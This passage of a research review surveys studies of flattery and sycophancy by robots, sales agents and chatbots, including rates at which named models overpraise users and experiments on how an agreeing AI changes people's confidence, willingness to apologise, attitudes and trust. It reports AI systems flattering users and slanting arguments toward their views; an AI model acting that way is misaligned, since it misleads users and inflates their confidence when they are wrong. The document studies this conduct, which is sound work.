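Chai and colleagues then tested two ways of making the robot seem more human. A more human appearance did not change the motives people inferred. Drawing attention to the robot's thought processes led people to see more motive behind its remarks and strengthened their preference for praise over flattery.

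A likely reason is that having a motive involves wanting something and working out how to get it. A human-looking face is little evidence of either, but a description of how the robot thinks suggests that it could plan, which is part of what Gray, Gray and Wegner called agency. Lee similarly found that a recorded human voice made no difference to the effect of flattery. If the robot result carries over to chatbots, people might be more suspicious of a compliment from a chatbot that displays its reasoning first.

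Surprisingly, people saw no motive in a robot working for a shop, even though the shop wants to sell things and readers of Chan and Sengupta's leaflet easily recognised that. Perhaps customers judge whoever is speaking and don't usually think about who is behind the machine. Sundar and Nass's experiment gives some support to this. According to Chiasson, people told to think of the programmers found the tutor less friendly and less effective than people who thought only of the computer did. A robot's advantage as a flatterer might therefore shrink if something reminded customers that the shop had written its lines.

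Other research on shops only partly agrees with these findings. In *Hey Robot, Tell It to Me Straight*, Naito, Rea and Kanda (2023) compared human and robot shopkeepers in three online studies with more than 1,300 people. They expected robots to be better suited than humans to blunt communication and data-based advice, and they found that traditional customer service was best suited to human shopkeepers. This result is consistent with people preferring praise from humans, but if traditional service includes flattering the customer, it is harder to reconcile with people's greater tolerance of flattery from robots. The comparison is indirect because the service styles differed in more than their use of compliments.

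### AI agents that sell

Customers may expect more flattery from a luxury boutique than from a supermarket. *When Flattery Backfires* (Sun, Liao and Yang, 2026) tested whether flattery from an AI sales agent has different effects for luxury and mass-market brands. In the study, 167 people chatted with an agent that recommended products for one of the two kinds of brand and flattered them to varying degrees. More flattery made the agent seem both warmer and less authentic. Both perceptions helped to explain people's attitude to the brand and their intention to buy, with warmth improving them and inauthenticity harming them.

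The pattern was the same for both brands, so the results don't support the idea that flattery suits luxury goods better, but they don't rule it out either. With about 42 people in each combination of brand and flattery, the experiment was likely to detect a difference between the brands only if it was very large, around 0.9 standard deviations. Sun and colleagues assigned the flattery at random but could not assign how warm or inauthentic the agent seemed. Their evidence that flattery affects these impressions is therefore stronger than their evidence about how the impressions influence buying.

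This doesn't necessarily conflict with Chai and colleagues' finding that people see no motive in a robot's flattery, because a compliment can seem inauthentic without seeming selfish. A printed card that calls its reader wonderful is not an attempt to manipulate anyone, but the reader knows that the printer has never met them. The flattering agent may have seemed hollow in this way. It may also have seemed pushy, since it was also recommending products, and a rating of inauthenticity doesn't distinguish between these impressions.

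### How often chatbots overpraise

Language models can flatter users and also shift their own stated opinions to match the users'. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025) varied the two behaviors separately in an experiment with 224 people. Excessive praise is common enough to matter by itself. Using their own measure of unwarranted praise, Vennemeyer and colleagues found it in 12% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15% from GPT-5.4, 29% from Qwen3 30B and 32% from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

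These averages hide large differences between subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 0.3% of its replies about chemistry and 1.3% of those about economics, but in 41.9% of those about moral reasoning. GPT-5.4 did so in 53.9% of its replies about moral reasoning, and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 67.7%. Models also treated sentences with no depth as profound. When given "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance," Claude Sonnet 4.6 complimented its "poetic, contemplative quality".

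Models therefore overpraise most where users are least able to check whether the praise is deserved. A student can look up the answer to a chemistry question but can't look up whether a moral argument is good. According to Jones, human flatterers also do best when they exploit that kind of uncertainty.

The replies that Vennemeyer and colleagues judged excessive include one that praised a therapist's shallow moral argument as something "most people would not arrive at naturally". Fogg and Nass's sincere-praise group believed that the computer had compared them with hundreds of other people, and a user could easily think this remark came from a similar comparison. The students in the flattery group knew that their compliments were random, but a chatbot's user normally gets no such notice. A notice might not help much, since *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*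 (2026) found that warning people that an AI was sycophantic changed their opinion of it but left them just as susceptible to its influence.

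## What an agreeing AI does to a person's judgement

Praise mostly changes how people feel about themselves and the speaker, but agreement can also change what they do next. Someone told they were right to shout at their sister has less reason to apologise to her. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied quarrels of this kind in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They examined social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image, and not only a factual claim. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", it contradicts the user but still gives the approval they may have wanted.

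### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the poster in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about actions that could harm the user or someone else. Another language model classified the replies, and the researchers checked its classifications against human raters'.

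In the advice requests, people endorsed 39% of users' actions and the models endorsed about 87%, a little over twice as many. The average gap was 48 percentage points. The Decoder gives the range across models as 38 to 55 points, so even the least approving model endorsed 77%. According to the paper's abstract, the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This figure is also in percentage points, since the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the 39% human baseline. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* repeats it as "49 percent more likely", which sounds like a ratio and would put the models at only about 58%.

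The models sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit posts. The human rate was zero because the researchers had picked posts where people had not sided with the poster. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of potentially harmful actions that included pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work and submitting it.

According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), these rates include only replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected the action, because raters could not reliably tell implicit endorsement from neutrality. For the median model, that left 885 of the 3,027 replies to advice requests, so the 87% describes less than a third of the replies. When the researchers counted the other replies in different ways, the models still endorsed actions far more often than people did.

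The tests ran from March to August 2025, on models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) has since put standard questions to 102 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, and the average slant has shown no clear trend since 2024.

### Approval against condemnation

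Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum, over matters such as household chores or extended family. They read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

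Everyone then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship. The repair score combined their willingness to apologise, to try to improve the situation and to change their own behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower people who received approval scored, on 7-point scales, than those who received disapproval.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
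|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, human or AI label (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest, though still substantial, for real disputes, perhaps because people know far more about their own quarrels than any reply can address. The published confidence intervals imply a d of about 0.6 for feeling in the right and 0.25 for willingness to repair.

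Participants who imagined a dispute also wrote a message to the other person. In an exploratory analysis of these messages, 75% of people apologised or admitted fault after disapproval, compared with 50% after approval. Writing an apology is closer to behaviour than ticking a box, but apologising had no consequences here because nobody was going to receive the messages.

People nevertheless rated the replies that took their side 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the agreeing AI's competence and integrity 6% to 9% more, and were about 13% more inclined to use it again.

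The experiments can't separate the effect of approval from the effect of condemnation. In the live chat, the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as implied approval.

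It is also unclear who was mistaken in the live chat. In the imagined disputes, the Reddit verdict provides a standard, and approval moved people away from it. The real disputes had no such verdict, and the researchers had asked for ambiguous ones, so some participants who came away more convinced they were right may have been right.

One likely reason for the effect is that the approving chatbot rarely brought up the other person's perspective. It did so in fewer than 10% of its messages, far less often than the disapproving chatbot. An angry person could go through all eight rounds without having to think about how the other person saw the quarrel.

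### The same reply from a person or a machine

The experiment with 801 people varied both the verdict and its stated source. GPT-4o wrote all the text that participants read, but the researchers told some of them that it came from another person and others that it came from an AI. It is one of the few direct tests of whether the same agreement affects people differently when they think it comes from a human rather than a machine.

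People thought considerably better of the adviser when it was labelled human. They rated the quality of its reply 0.64 points higher, and trusted its competence 0.56 points more and its integrity 1.09 points more. The label had no detectable effect on how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends, and it did not detectably change the effect of approval on either. The strong form of CASA, which predicts that labels matter little, fits the results for judgement but not those for trust.

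The published figures give a rough idea of how much the label could have changed the effect of approval without the experiment detecting it. Approval raised the feeling of being in the right by 1.55 points in the regression and by 1.53 averaged over both labels. If the regression used 0-and-1 coding, as the width of its intervals suggests, then 1.55 is the effect under one label, and the effect under the other must have been almost the same. The margin of error on the difference between them would be about half a point, which is a third of the effect on feeling in the right but nearly half the effect on willingness to repair. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agreement still influences people when it is labelled as coming from an AI, but weaker evidence that the label doesn't change the size of that influence.

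The researchers also used replies in an impersonal, machine-like style, so participants who were told a human had written them were reading an unusual human, a stranger who wrote like a chatbot. A close friend's agreement might carry more weight than a stranger's because the friend knows the people involved, or less because people expect friends to be loyal.

People trusted the supposed human more but were not more influenced, possibly because a good argument for their own side stays with them whoever wrote it. Another possible explanation is that two effects of the label cancel out, because people often credit machines with less integrity than humans but more objectivity.

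### When agreement counts as evidence

Objectivity matters because agreement, like praise, is informative only if the speaker would have withheld it from someone who was wrong. Suppose a woman thinks it equally likely that she was right or wrong in a quarrel. An impartial adviser sides with 90% of people who are right and 10% of people who are wrong, so its approval should raise her confidence from 50% to 90%. An indulgent adviser also sides with 90% of people who are right, but it sides with 51% of those who are wrong, as the models did with the Reddit posters. Its approval should raise her confidence only to about 64%, so if she mistakes it for an impartial adviser, she will be far too confident that she was right.

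Cheng and colleagues found a pattern that fits this reasoning. In the experiment with source labels, approval had a stronger effect on how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends when they considered the adviser more objective. Participants also described approving chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In their 2025 version, Cheng and colleagues report that participants in the live chat mentioned objectivity about as often after approval as after condemnation.

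But the researchers only measured how objective participants thought the adviser was; they did not vary it experimentally. Some people may have called the adviser objective because they had already accepted its verdict. A better test would tell some participants that the adviser sides with nearly everyone, although the failure of warning labels suggests that correcting the impression of objectivity may not be enough.

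### One-sided facts and validation

Political opinions are a useful second case because people usually already have a view and can hear facts on both sides. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version that validated their view, some with a version that questioned it, and some with the ordinary model. A control group talked about owning dogs and cats.

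*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that, compared with the pet conversation, the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised people's certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. The ordinary model had no significant effect on extremity, although the researchers had expected one. These shifts are small, but they followed a single brief conversation about an issue on which many Americans have held firm views for years.

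The second experiment used GPT-5 and extended the test to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Across the experiments, discussing policy with a validating chatbot also inflated people's belief that they were better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This effect may not carry over to personal advice, because in the three-week study reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, an affirming AI did not lead people to rate themselves further above average than a neutral one did.

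Participants saw validating chatbots as unbiased and those that disagreed with them as highly biased. The same mistake makes agreement misleading in the example of the quarrel. The finding also suggests that people judge bias partly by whether they like the answer.

In the third experiment, 1,183 people talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. Rathje and colleagues told some of the validating and disagreeing chatbots to provide facts and others to provide none. When the chatbots gave facts, people who had talked to a validating chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than those who had talked to a disagreeing one. When the chatbots gave no facts, there was no detectable difference. How much people enjoyed the conversation depended on whether the chatbot validated them, not on whether it gave facts.

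So a chatbot that calls someone's position thoughtful may please them without changing their views, while one that lists only the studies on their side makes them more extreme, even if every study is sound. This is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' finding that making a reply warm and informal had no detectable effect on how strongly people felt they were in the right. In a quarrel, though, there are few studies to cite, and the chatbot's verdict on who is right may itself have the effect that one-sided facts had here.

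In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) examined selective evidence using psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle, in which people try to discover the rule behind a sequence of numbers. If a person suspects that the rule is "even numbers going up" and sees only examples that fit, they will grow confident even if the real rule is just "numbers going up". People who used an ordinary GPT model became more confident without getting closer to the rule, and the effect was much the same when the model was told to confirm their guess. Randomly chosen examples would have exposed many wrong guesses.

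### Advice that drew people together

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether a sycophantic AI pushes people further in whatever direction they already lean, as the experiments so far suggest it should. They found the opposite in a study of about 1,500 Americans and 30 decisions. They took almost all the decisions from an existing collection by other economists, so they could not choose ones that favoured a particular result. The decisions, most of which involved real money, included dividing money with a stranger, investing in a fund, estimating a tax bill and rating a policy that raises both incomes and prices.

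Each participant faced ten decisions. They first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending a stranger little or a lot. The researchers then randomly gave them no chat, a chat with an ordinary AI, or a chat with an AI told to help them feel confident in their leaning. The chats lasted two and a half to four minutes and used either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

The ordinary AI was sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and in all 30 decisions it was more agreeable than disagreeable and more flattering than critical.

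Conlon and Schwardmann measured the effect of chatting with an ordinary AI by comparing people who leaned towards higher choices with people who leaned towards lower ones. Without a chat, the two groups' final choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. After a chat, those who leaned higher chose 0.113 standard deviations lower than they would have without it, and those who leaned lower chose 0.103 higher. This shrank the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 decisions, and the effect did not differ significantly between moral and non-moral decisions or between those with and without a correct answer.

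Few researchers had expected this. Of 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that the AI would drive the groups apart.

The size of the effect depends somewhat on how the researchers measured it. Three of the decisions were yes-or-no choices, where more random answers automatically bring two opposed groups closer. When the researchers replaced those choices with ratings of how sure people were, the overall narrowing fell to 0.13. Randomness can't explain the whole result, because the AI also made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on decisions that had a correct answer.

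Sycophancy did affect the participants. When the AI tried to build their confidence, 77% of its considerations were supportive and almost all the convergence disappeared. The groups' choices were then about as far apart as they were without a chat, but no further. More slant therefore had the harmful effect that critics expect when compared with less slant, but not when compared with no AI.

The most likely explanation is that slanted advice still contains information. If 62% of the considerations support a participant's leaning, 38% do not, and the participant may not have thought of some of those. The gap narrowed more when the AI stated more facts or mentioned a number close to the correct answer. The share of supporting arguments was the strongest predictor of the result and flattery the weakest, which agrees with Rathje and colleagues' finding about facts.

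### Users who expect the slant

Conlon and Schwardmann propose that people also correct for sycophancy. In their model, two users with different opinions consult an AI that has useful information but slants it towards each user's opinion. If the users know how large the slant is, they can subtract it and recover the information.

In a made-up example, one person thinks a used bicycle is worth £30 and another thinks £70. The AI estimates £50 but tells each person a figure closer to their own. Each person corrects for the slant they expect, then settles halfway between their original estimate and the corrected figure.

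| Actual slant | Expected slant | What the AI tells them | Where they end up | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | £10 | £40 and £60 | £40 and £60 | £20 |
| £10 | none | £40 and £60 | £35 and £65 | £30 |
| £30 | £10 | £20 and £80 | £30 and £70 | £40 |
| £30 | none | £20 and £80 | £25 and £75 | £50 |

In this example, the final gap equals half the original gap plus the slant that users did not expect. Sycophancy of any size does no harm if people fully anticipate it, but it does harm when an AI is more sycophantic than people are used to. The third row resembles what happened with the confidence-building AI. The model also predicts that naive users will converge less, and in the experiment, people who used AI less than once a week did converge less than regular users.

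However, people's opinions can converge even when they don't correct for slant. In the second row, both users believe everything they hear, yet the gap between them shrinks from £40 to £30, because a mild slant still leaves the AI's figure closer to the middle than either opinion. The evidence for correction therefore depends largely on the difference between frequent and infrequent users, who may differ in other ways, such as how well they ask questions.

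The model also fits poorly with how people describe these systems. Someone who subtracts the slant from a chatbot's advice should be able to say that it is slanted, but Rathje and colleagues' participants considered validating chatbots unbiased. People might correct for the slant without noticing, as they might with a relative who likes everything they cook, but no one has shown that they do.

United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes another, more pessimistic theoretical model by Chandra and colleagues (2026), in which even a perfectly rational user can spiral into delusion. The user suggests a hunch, the AI affirms it, and the user returns with a bolder version, which the AI also affirms. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants made each decision after about three minutes of conversation, which left little time for such a loop. The participants' average results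 could also hide harmful effects of agreement on a small number of people.

### What the agreeing AI is compared with

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from what each one compared with an agreeing AI.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | An AI that condemned the user's actions | Agreement made people feel more in the right |
| Rathje and colleagues, gun control | A chat about pets | Validation made attitudes more extreme, but the ordinary AI had no significant effect |
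| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chat | The ordinary AI narrowed the gap, and the more sycophantic AI had no significant effect |

The two studies that compared an ordinary chatbot with a control that offered no advice both found that the chatbot did not make people more extreme. Cheng and colleagues found a large effect, but they compared approval with condemnation, so the condemnation may have caused part of it. In Rathje and colleagues' study, the validating and questioning chatbots left attitudes about 5 points apart, and validation accounted for 2.68 of those points. If the same proportion held in Cheng and colleagues' live chat about real conflicts, approval would account for a little over half of the difference of 1.04. This is only a rough guide, because the proportion could easily be different for a quarrel than for gun control.

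*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a more direct test in a footnote. Two of its authors, Myra Cheng and Cinoo Lee, also worked on the Science paper. In a preregistered study with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one in conflict scenarios. After a single conversation, the sycophantic AI did not lead people to blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This counts against a claim in Stanford University (2026), a summary of Cheng and colleagues' work, that agreeable AI made users less empathetic. Cheng and colleagues' main results concern whether people felt they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends.

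In their main experiments, Ibrahim and colleagues made the AI neutral by having a model write a reply without instructions to take a side, then removing any remaining validating language in a second step. If the conflict study used a similar AI for comparison, that AI was more impartial than an ordinary chatbot.

The null result may mean that approval does little harm by itself, in which case most of the effect Cheng and colleagues found came from condemnation making people doubt themselves. Or people may treat a neutral reply as mild approval, as they also found, in which case a neutral AI could do some of the same harm and the comparison would hide it. The studies also measured different outcomes. Someone can feel more justified and less inclined to apologise without blaming the other person more.

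Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic AI moved the average participant only about 0.09 standard deviations further towards their own leaning than the ordinary AI did, compared with about 0.6 in the live chat about real conflicts. This is partly because they compared two degrees of agreeableness, rather than approval with condemnation, but the subject matter probably matters too. An AI can tell someone how to calculate a tax bill, but in a quarrel it usually has only what the user has chosen to tell it, so it has less information of its own to offset the slant. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that agreement may do more to confirm people's views in matters tied to their identity. The moral decisions in their study mostly concerned money and strangers, so they don't settle the question for families and friends.

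The right comparison depends on its purpose. A person deciding whether to ask a chatbot about a quarrel needs to know how they would judge it without one. A company deciding how agreeable to make its chatbot needs a comparison with a less agreeable version. Separating the effects of approval and condemnation would require an experiment in which people discuss a real conflict with an approving, neutral or critical AI, or don't use AI, and then answer the same questions about blame and making amends.

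## When people notice flattery, and which systems they trust and choose

An AI that agrees with people can influence them repeatedly only if they keep using it. Among humans, suspicion limits the effect of flattery, because someone who agrees with everything soon sounds insincere. Chatbot users don't always become suspicious. Some don't notice the agreement, and others notice and like it.

### How agreement starts to look like flattery

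In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Yuan Sun and Ting Wang had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, varying whether it complimented them and whether it moved towards their opinions. Every version began with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's view. Some versions then kept presenting both sides, while others gave supporters only the benefits and sceptics only the risks. Half of each kind used praise such as "That's an excellent point!", and the other half stayed neutral and professional.

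Participants then rated how artificial and insincere the replies seemed, and how much the chatbot seemed to be pretending in order to please them. Reversing these ratings gives a perceived authenticity score from 1 to 7.

| Average perceived authenticity | Kept giving both sides | Shifted to the user's side |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 3.71 | 4.09 |
| Complimentary tone | 4.03 | 3.55 |

Shifting lowered authenticity by about half a point when the chatbot also paid compliments, and raised it by 0.38 points when it did not. The difference between these two effects is narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.033). Taken separately, either effect could be zero, since the published standard errors put the loss between −0.07 and 1.03 points and the gain between −0.19 and 0.95.

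Sun and Wang suggest that people become suspicious once enough cues accumulate. Suppose a user says that self-driving cars could be hacked. If the chatbot replies with other risks, the user can explain the reply by assuming that hacking is a real problem. If the chatbot also says that the remark shows great insight, the user has to explain why it is praising something most people would have thought of. An attempt to please would explain both the praise and the agreement, so the user begins to doubt the agreement too.

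Compliments did not have this effect when the chatbot kept presenting both sides, probably because a speaker who only wanted to please would have stopped raising objections. Jones similarly advised human flatterers to disagree about small things.

He also thought agreement was most flattering from someone who had started with a different opinion. One participant, whose neutral-toned chatbot had moved towards his view, did not believe it was programmed to agree and wrote, "I think I was making good points about the future of driverless cars". People seem to take such a shift as evidence that they are right, and they can enjoy that even when it comes from a machine.

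The compliments may not fully explain the results. The neutral chatbots were also more formal and concise, and participants rated the complimentary chatbots only slightly higher for friendliness and praise (4.97 versus 4.81).

### Three routes to trust

Sun and Wang examined three feelings through which a chatbot's behaviour might affect trust: reactance (the irritation and resistance people feel when someone seems to be pushing them towards an opinion), social presence (the sense of being in contact with a person), and perceived authenticity. For each, they estimated how much the chatbot's behaviour changed the feeling and how closely the feeling was related to trust, then multiplied the two estimates.

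The table gives the results in points on 7-point scales, with 95% confidence intervals. Cognitive trust is the belief that the chatbot is reliable and well informed, while affective trust is closer to an emotional bond.

| Route | Cognitive trust | Affective trust | Intention to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting, through lower reactance | 0.25 (0.08 to 0.42) | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.04) | 0.15 (0.05 to 0.28) |
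| Compliments, through social presence | 0.16 (0.03 to 0.32) | 0.27 (0.06 to 0.50) | 0.17 (0.03 to 0.36) |
| Shifting, through authenticity, both tones together | −0.01 (−0.10 to 0.08) | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.05) | −0.01 (−0.09 to 0.06) |
| How much compliments changed the effect of shifting through authenticity | −0.16 (−0.37 to −0.01) | −0.14 (−0.20 to −0.05) | −0.12 (−0.24 to −0.05) |

When the chatbot shifted towards the user's opinion, it reduced reactance from 2.75 to 2.09. Lower reactance was associated with more cognitive trust and a greater intention to use the chatbot. It was not associated with more affective trust, although Sun and Wang describe all three results as significant. Compliments raised social presence from 3.56 to 4.10, and social presence was most strongly related to affective trust.

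Sun and Wang conclude that people trust a chatbot less when it both compliments them and shifts its opinions. In their analysis, such a chatbot lost trust by seeming less authentic but gained trust through lower reactance and greater social presence, so people may not have trusted it less overall. These explanations are also uncertain, since people who already trusted a chatbot may have rated it as more authentic for that reason.

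The conversations did not change participants' average attitude to self-driving cars. Among people who started with a definite opinion, 73% of those who used the neutral, shifting chatbot kept or strengthened it, compared with 57% of those who used the neutral chatbot that presented both sides. With about 56 people in each group, the difference is roughly nine people, and Sun and Wang treat it as exploratory.

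### Noticing without objecting

In the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, Sun says that people can often recognise excessive flattery but that subtle shifts of opinion are much harder to detect. Participants' comments support the claim about flattery. In the group whose chatbot both flattered them and shifted its opinions, 26 people expressed scepticism, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously.

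The evidence that people miss subtle shifts is weaker. Participants did rate the shifting chatbots as more adaptable than the others (4.58 against 4.01). One man noticed the change and approved, because he thought an AI should adjust when a user has valid arguments. Users can therefore notice a chatbot changing its position and still not call it flattery, since a reasonable listener also changes their mind after hearing a good argument.

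People find it harder to recognise sycophancy when they don't know the right answer. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) had novices work on machine-learning problems with a more and a less sycophantic chatbot. The novices rated the two as similarly helpful and reliable, and attributed differences in the replies to their own prompts or the task. One participant blamed their poor performance with the sycophantic chatbot on having asked it irrelevant or uninformed questions. Another rated the less sycophantic chatbot as unreliable because it had insisted that the problem was overfitting, meaning that the model had learned the quirks of its training data. The participant still did not believe this, but their own theory was wrong. People who can't tell that they are wrong may therefore think less of a system for correcting them.

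Some people recognise sycophancy and value it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions about ChatGPT. About 9.5% of the discussions contained serious concerns about sycophancy, such as that it could validate harmful thoughts or encourage people to cut off relationships, but only 1.3% mentioned a loss of trust. Other users defended it by comparing it to the acceptance therapists offer their clients. These percentages don't show how common each opinion is among ordinary users, most of whom never post about the subject.

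### How trust changes as validation increases

The experiments so far compared two degrees of sycophancy, but *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, by Dian Yu and Pei-Luen Patrick Rau, compared five. About 1,000 people read descriptions of conflicts at work or in private life, each followed by an AI's reply to the person describing it. Critical replies questioned that person's view, neutral ones neither supported nor opposed it, and affirmative ones gave it polite, limited support. Sycophantic replies took the person's side and praised them, and hyper-sycophantic ones glorified their view.

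Readers easily recognised the differences. Their ratings of sycophancy, on items such as "just telling me what I wanted to hear", rose from each level to the next, with an especially large jump between affirmative and sycophantic replies. But trust and perceived competence rose from critical to neutral or affirmative replies, then fell for sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic ones. The fall was clearer for conflicts at work than for private ones.

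A likely explanation is that some validation shows the user that the AI has understood the problem and is not hostile. Once the user feels understood, further validation adds little and makes the reply look biased, and so less useful as advice.

The curve also helps explain why studies of trust seem to disagree. Suppose, using invented numbers, that average trust is 4.0 for critical replies, 5.0 for affirmative ones and 4.5 for sycophantic ones. Sycophancy would then appear to raise trust by half a point in an experiment that compared sycophantic replies with critical ones, and to lower it by half a point in one that compared them with affirmative ones. Cheng and colleagues, who found greater trust in an agreeing AI, compared it with one that told people they were in the wrong.

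*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment whose results fit the curve. In it, 83 people talked to a chatbot to prepare for an online discussion. Average trust was 4.56 for a chatbot that opposed their view, 5.49 for a balanced one and 5.17 for one that reinforced their view. People trusted the opposing chatbot significantly less than either of the others, although those who used it tended to praise its reasoning. The difference between the other two could be due to chance.

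Recognising sycophancy did not greatly reduce trust. Yu and Rau's test statistics imply that, after accounting for their other factors, the level of validation explains about a quarter of the remaining variation in perceived sycophancy but less than 3% of the remaining variation in trust.

Warmth also peaked at affirmative replies, except in private conflicts about relationships, where it rose again for hyper-sycophantic replies. People may accept extravagant support when someone has been hurt but find it ridiculous in a dispute about a work deadline.

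Two features of the study may have made participants more critical of flattery than they would otherwise be. They read about other people's conflicts, which made them partly bystanders, and bystanders judge flatterers more harshly than the people being flattered do. They also rated several replies in a row, so a gushing reply would have stood out beside a restrained one, a contrast that someone who uses one chatbot every day doesn't see.

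### An accurate chatbot that people like less

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, by Wajiha Naveed and Brandon Fain, each person rated only one of four chatbot personas, all of which used GPT-5.4-mini. The personas answered 53% to 54% of general-knowledge questions correctly. In another test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The objective persona, told to judge claims on their merits, finished with 82% of its answers correct, compared with 60% for the ordinary assistant, 45% for the mildly sycophantic persona and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one.

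Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of these personas. On 5-point scales, the objective persona scored lower than the ordinary assistant, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. The two sycophantic personas also scored higher than the objective one on respect and satisfaction. Neither one's scores differed significantly from the ordinary assistant's.

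This does not mean that people preferred wrong answers, because the policy questions had no agreed right answer. Participants also never saw the accuracy test, so they could not have known that one persona was more reliable and could only observe how each treated their opinions. About 37% of discussions changed a participant's opinion at least slightly, with no significant difference between personas. Participants' confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the objective persona and 4% of those with the ordinary assistant. This may be part of what they disliked, although the evidence for the difference is borderline.

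A second study tested feedback on writing, where accuracy is more likely to be useful. In it, 198 people drafted emails, got feedback from one of the personas and revised their drafts. They added about 15 words after feedback from the objective persona and 7 to 9 after feedback from the others. Another AI graded the final emails, and their quality did not differ detectably between personas. The task, writing two short complaint emails, may have been too easy for better criticism to matter.

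Hall and Hart (2026) found a similar split between liking and learning on a more personal subject. According to Lee's Korean-language article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026), 438 people each chose a relationship problem and discussed it with a validating, challenging or ordinary chatbot. Users of the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more willing to use it again. Users of the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth.

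The ordinary chatbot produced about the same liking, enjoyment and depth of thought as the validating one. This matches Naveed and Fain's finding that extra sycophancy did not improve people's ratings. People can feel they have learned something without making a better decision, and Lee points out that Hall and Hart did not measure the decisions.

### What people want from friends and get from AI

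People may like validation from a chatbot because it resembles what they want from friends. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, examines this in five preregistered studies with 3,075 people.

In the first study, 228 people described a personal problem and rated how important various kinds of support would be, either from an AI or from someone close to them. They valued emotional support, such as care and understanding (d = 0.77), and esteem support, such as validation and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64), much more from a person than from an AI. They valued information roughly equally from either source.

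In the second study, 391 people discussed a problem with either a sycophantic AI, which affirmed their views, or a neutral one. Those who used the sycophantic AI thought they got more emotional support (d = 0.54) and esteem support (d = 0.73), but not more information. These were the kinds of support that people had said mattered more from a friend.

In the third study, 592 people talked to an AI about a problem and then imagined discussing it with a friend, relative or partner. Those who had used the sycophantic AI expected that making the other person understand would take slightly more effort (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). The claim in the paper's title that human interaction feels "more effortful" comes from this study, which measured people's expectations after one chat, not how later conversations went.

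### Three weeks with an agreeing AI

The fourth study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it twelve times, often something unwise they were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

People generally still preferred to ask close friends and family for advice rather than the AI, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group (d = 0.19). Feeling understood statistically accounted for 59% of the difference, finding the chats helpful for 48%, and being in a good mood afterwards for 34%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the explanations overlap. Feeling more certain did not account for any of the difference.

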